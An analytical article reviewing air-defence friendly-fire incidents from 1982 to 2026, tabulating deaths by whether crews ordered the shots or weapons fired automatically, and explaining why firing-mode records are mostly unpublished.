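On 26 February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen*, which was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea, detected a drone that gave no friendly reply. The crew asked their allies whose it was, and nobody claimed it. *Hessen* fired two SM-2 missiles, the type that *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* used, but both failed for technical reasons and fell into the sea. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper on a separate mission.

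The Reaper was uncrewed, so a hit would have killed no one in the air. The ship's crew asked allies about the drone before firing, which *Gettysburg*'s captain failed to do ten months later, but those allies did not know about it. The mistake had no effect because two missiles were faulty.

### The incidents in one table

The table lists the most likely account of each incident in which an air-defence weapon killed someone by mistake, or hit or fired at something friendly. Evidence is "strong" where a court or official inquiry has published a finding on the point, and "weak" where the account depends mostly on inference.

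| Date | Weapon and what it hit | Mode | Who or what decided to fire | Deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | Argentine 35 mm guns; two Argentine aircraft | Not published | Probably the gun crews | 2 | Fair |
| 10 Feb 1983 | Phalanx on *Antrim*; drone wreckage struck the ship | Not published | Unclear whether the gun fired | 1, not counted | Weak on the gun's role |
| 3 Jul 1988 | Aegis on *Vincennes*; Iran Air 655 | A person ordered each launch | The captain | 290 | Strong |
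| 11 Oct 1989 | Phalanx on *El Paso*; bridge of *Iwo Jima* | Probably automatic | Probably the gun, at a falling drone | 1 | Strong on the death, weak on the mode |
| 25 Feb 1991 | Phalanx on *Jarrett*; *Missouri* | Probably automatic | Probably the gun, at chaff | 0 | Fair |
| 4 Jun 1996 | Phalanx on *Yugiri*; American A-6E | Unclear | The gunnery officer, who gave the order too early | 0 | Strong on the order, weak on the mode |
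| 23 Mar 2003 | Patriot; British Tornado | Probably semi-automatic | The crew, acting on a wrong label | 2 | Strong on the death, fair on the mode |
| 2 Apr 2003 | Patriot; Lieutenant White's F/A-18 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Probably the computer, after an order to make launchers ready | 1 | Strong on the death, fair on the decision |
| 12 Oct 2007 | Oerlikon gun at Lohatla; its own regiment | Manual | The gunners fired; a broken mechanism let the barrel swing | 9 | Fair; full report unpublished |
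| 17 Jul 2014 | Buk; MH17 | Not published | Probably an unidentified crew | 298 | Strong on the weapon, weak on the mode |
| 8 Jan 2020 | Tor-M1; PS752 | A person fired | The operator, without permission | 176 | Fair; mostly Iranian evidence |
| 26 Feb 2024 | SM-2 from *Hessen*; missed an American drone | Probably semi-automatic | The ship's crew | 0 | Fair |
| 25 Aug 2024 | Iron Dome; Israeli patrol boat | Probably semi-automatic | Probably an officer, firing at a drone | 1 | Fair; early findings only |
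| 22 Dec 2024 | Aegis on *Gettysburg*; American F/A-18F | Probably semi-automatic | The captain | 0 | Strong on the order |

The confirmed deaths total 780, including 764 on the three airliners. The real total is higher. In 2001 a Ukrainian missile apparently hit a Siberia Airlines jet during an exercise, killing 78 people. In December 2024 Russian air-defence fire damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet, which crashed in Kazakhstan with 38 deaths. Neither case is in the table, because too little is public about who fired and how.

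### Sorting the deaths

| Cause | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire at a wrong target | *Iwo Jima*, Lieutenant White | 2 |
| Malfunction | Lohatla, the Israeli patrol boat | 10 |
| Shots that people ordered | The Argentine aircraft, Iran Air 655, the Tornado, MH17, PS752 | 768 |

Ordered shots account for 98% of the deaths, mainly because airliners carry so many people. Without the three airliners, malfunctions killed ten people, ordered shots four and automatic fire two. With numbers this small, a single disputed fact can change the picture:

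| Case | What is in dispute | Where the deaths would move |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant White | Whether an officer ordered the launch, as Central Command stated | To ordered shots |
| *Iwo Jima* | Whether an operator fired the second burst by hand | To ordered shots |
| The Tornado | Whether the battery fired automatically | To automatic fire |
| MH17 | Whether the crew approved the shot or left it to the Buk | To automatic fire |
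| The patrol boat | Whether the missile switched targets or only its fragments hit the boat | To ordered shots, if an officer approved the launch |

Automatic fire could therefore have killed nobody or as many as four people, or 302 if the Buk also fired by itself. The best estimate is two, though the evidence for each death is incomplete. The Tornado deaths should probably still be attributed to a human decision, because the Patriot crew fired the missile, according to both the British inquiry and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Lohatla deaths would still count as the result of a malfunction even if software had turned the gun, since a software fault is a malfunction too.

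Knowing who decided to fire does not settle who was to blame. Before *Vincennes* fired, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to an American jet landing on a carrier. According to Bode and Watts, the captain did not know about the change. Anyone who asked for the altitude of the old track would have heard about a descending aircraft, which was what the crew believed they were facing. The captain ordered the shot, but the change may have helped persuade him.

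### Have automatic air defences killed anyone?

The common assumption that these weapons have no confirmed lethal effects can mean that they never select people as targets, that no weapon with artificial intelligence has killed anyone, or that nobody has died from automatic fire. The evidence is different for each claim.

A 2015 briefing for the British Parliament said that air defences are "not used against human targets". Bode and Watts quote it and then describe the airliners that air defences have shot down. The briefing is nearly right about what the weapons aim at, but they can still kill people, as Lieutenant White's death showed.

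A United Nations report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 attack drones had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, but it did not say explicitly that the drones had killed anyone. In 2021 Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones, wrote that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it was probably the first known killing by an "artificial intelligence-based" autonomous weapon, according to WRVO (2021). Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) narrowed this to weapons that use machine learning. Both descriptions leave out Phalanx and Patriot, whose firing rules people wrote by hand.

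By June 2026, reports had largely dropped the qualification about artificial intelligence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test in which drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) takes its title from the New Scientist report on the test. Futurism called it the first confirmed death from a fully autonomous weapon. But Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and one person's account is not enough to confirm it. Even if the test happened as described, the deaths may not have been the first of their kind. Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and it probably killed an officer on *Iwo Jima* about 35 years before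 the test.

The broadest version of the claim, that automatic air defences have killed nobody, is probably false. It holds only if the count is limited to deaths that a government has publicly found were caused by automatic fire, and no government appears to have published such a finding. The US Navy did not publish which mode *El Paso*'s gun was in, and Central Command attributed White's death to an officer's order, which Hawley disputes.

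There is also no clear case of an enemy pilot dying from automatic fire. The best candidates come from the Falklands War. On 12 May 1982, Sea Wolf missiles from the British frigate *Brilliant* destroyed two Argentine Skyhawks, killing both pilots. Sea Wolf could run automatically from detection to launch, but that does not show which mode the crew used. More recently, Ukrainian Patriot batteries have shot down Russian aircraft, but Ukraine does not publish which mode the batteries were in.

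Such deaths may well have happened without anyone recording them as automatic. Armed forces investigate when they kill their own airmen but usually have no reason to investigate enemy deaths, so the confirmed cases are mostly mistakes.

### Bahrain, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Investigators have to know which weapon fired before they can ask what mode it was in. During the American war with Iran in 2026, officials were wrong or unclear about which weapon had fired.

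In the early hours of 9 March an explosion injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood in Bahrain. US Central Command said the same day that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged to Reuters that a Patriot missile was involved and said it had intercepted a drone in the air, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Military Times. Bahrain did not say whose battery had fired, and neither Bahrain nor the United States produced evidence of a drone.

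Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the missile came from an American battery near Riffa. The battery had been there since at least 2009, while Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. Its unpaved roads and protective walls resembled those of an American site in Qatar. A video filmed near the battery shows a missile flying low, then a flash, but no explosion is heard in the remaining 19 seconds. Sound travels about 6.5 km in that time, so the blast was at least that far from the camera. This is consistent with a blast in Mahazza, about 7 km from the battery.

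The analysis did not establish why the missile exploded. If it hit a drone low over the houses, as Bahrain says, the weapon worked as its crew intended and the blast injured people below. Lewis and colleagues called such a shot "irresponsible", but thought it less likely than an explosion without a drone, which would suggest a malfunction or a false target. The firing mode is not public, so nobody outside the armed forces can say whether a soldier approved the launch.

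A week earlier, on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew ejected. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Iran also claimed to have shot down the jets.

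If the newspaper is right, the incident was a fighter pilot's mistake and did not involve automatic ground weapons. Central Command's statement could still be true, since a country's air defences include its fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but does not name the shooter.

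On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and an uncrewed boat picked up the pilot. One official first told reporters that an Iranian missile was the likely cause, and others later said that another American fighter may have hit the jet, according to Stephen N R's *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*. An Iranian news agency claimed the shootdown, then withdrew the claim. i24NEWS's *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts had seen no flashes on the ground and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who had shot the jet down. This counts against an Iranian missile, but President Trump said a mechanical failure was also possible. Central Command had announced no finding by 6 December.

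One American official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been "common" in the strait, because escorts fly close to drones and missiles that are hard to tell apart. None of those near misses appears in a public list.

### Why the record is incomplete

Armed forces keep many of their findings secret. The South African government never published the full Lohatla report, and the US Navy blacked out much of its report on *Gettysburg*. Digi24's *Haos pe portavionul USS Harry S. Truman* reports that a senior Navy official told reporters he felt no obligation to publish the disciplinary results. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew a weapon's exact firing criteria could avoid meeting them. It is harder to justify keeping secret which firing mode was in use during an accident in 1989.

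The weapon's operating mode is the detail most often missing. Published findings or detailed accounts establish it for only four of the nine incidents with confirmed deaths: *Vincennes*, White, Lohatla and PS752. For the other five, it can only be inferred from what the crew said or how much time they had. Sometimes nobody has the data, as when the Patriot battalion's recorders failed in 2003. Weapons that work without a radio link may make this worse because they may leave no operator log or video, as Small Wars Journal warns.

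Even official totals change. The Congressional Research Service's count of US aircraft lost or damaged rose from 42 in May 2026, as reported in Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*, to 81 by October. Some of the increase came from further fighting, but the researchers depend on press reports and official statements, without access to classified damage assessments. The Pentagon also moved casualties after 7 July 2026 from the Iran war's tally to a general one for overseas operations. The war's official death toll fell from 18 in August to 15 in December, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*.

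The most important missing number is how often these weapons fire automatically. The table contains six fatal shootings that people ordered, counting the two Argentine aircraft separately, and two from automatic fire. Whether automatic fire is safer depends on how many engagements of each kind there were. Suppose crews ordered 30,000 engagements over the same period. Six fatal mistakes would then be one in 5,000. If weapons in automatic mode made 10,000 engagements, their two fatal mistakes would be the same rate. If they made only 2,000, each automatic engagement would have been five times as likely to kill the wrong person.

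Engagements ordered by a person probably far outnumber automatic ones, since Iron Dome fires so often and its officers say they approve the launches. The small number of deaths from automatic fire may therefore reflect how seldom crews use automatic mode when friendly aircraft or ships are near. A proper comparison would also need the hours each weapon spent in automatic mode and the friendly traffic within its range, and no armed force publishes those figures.
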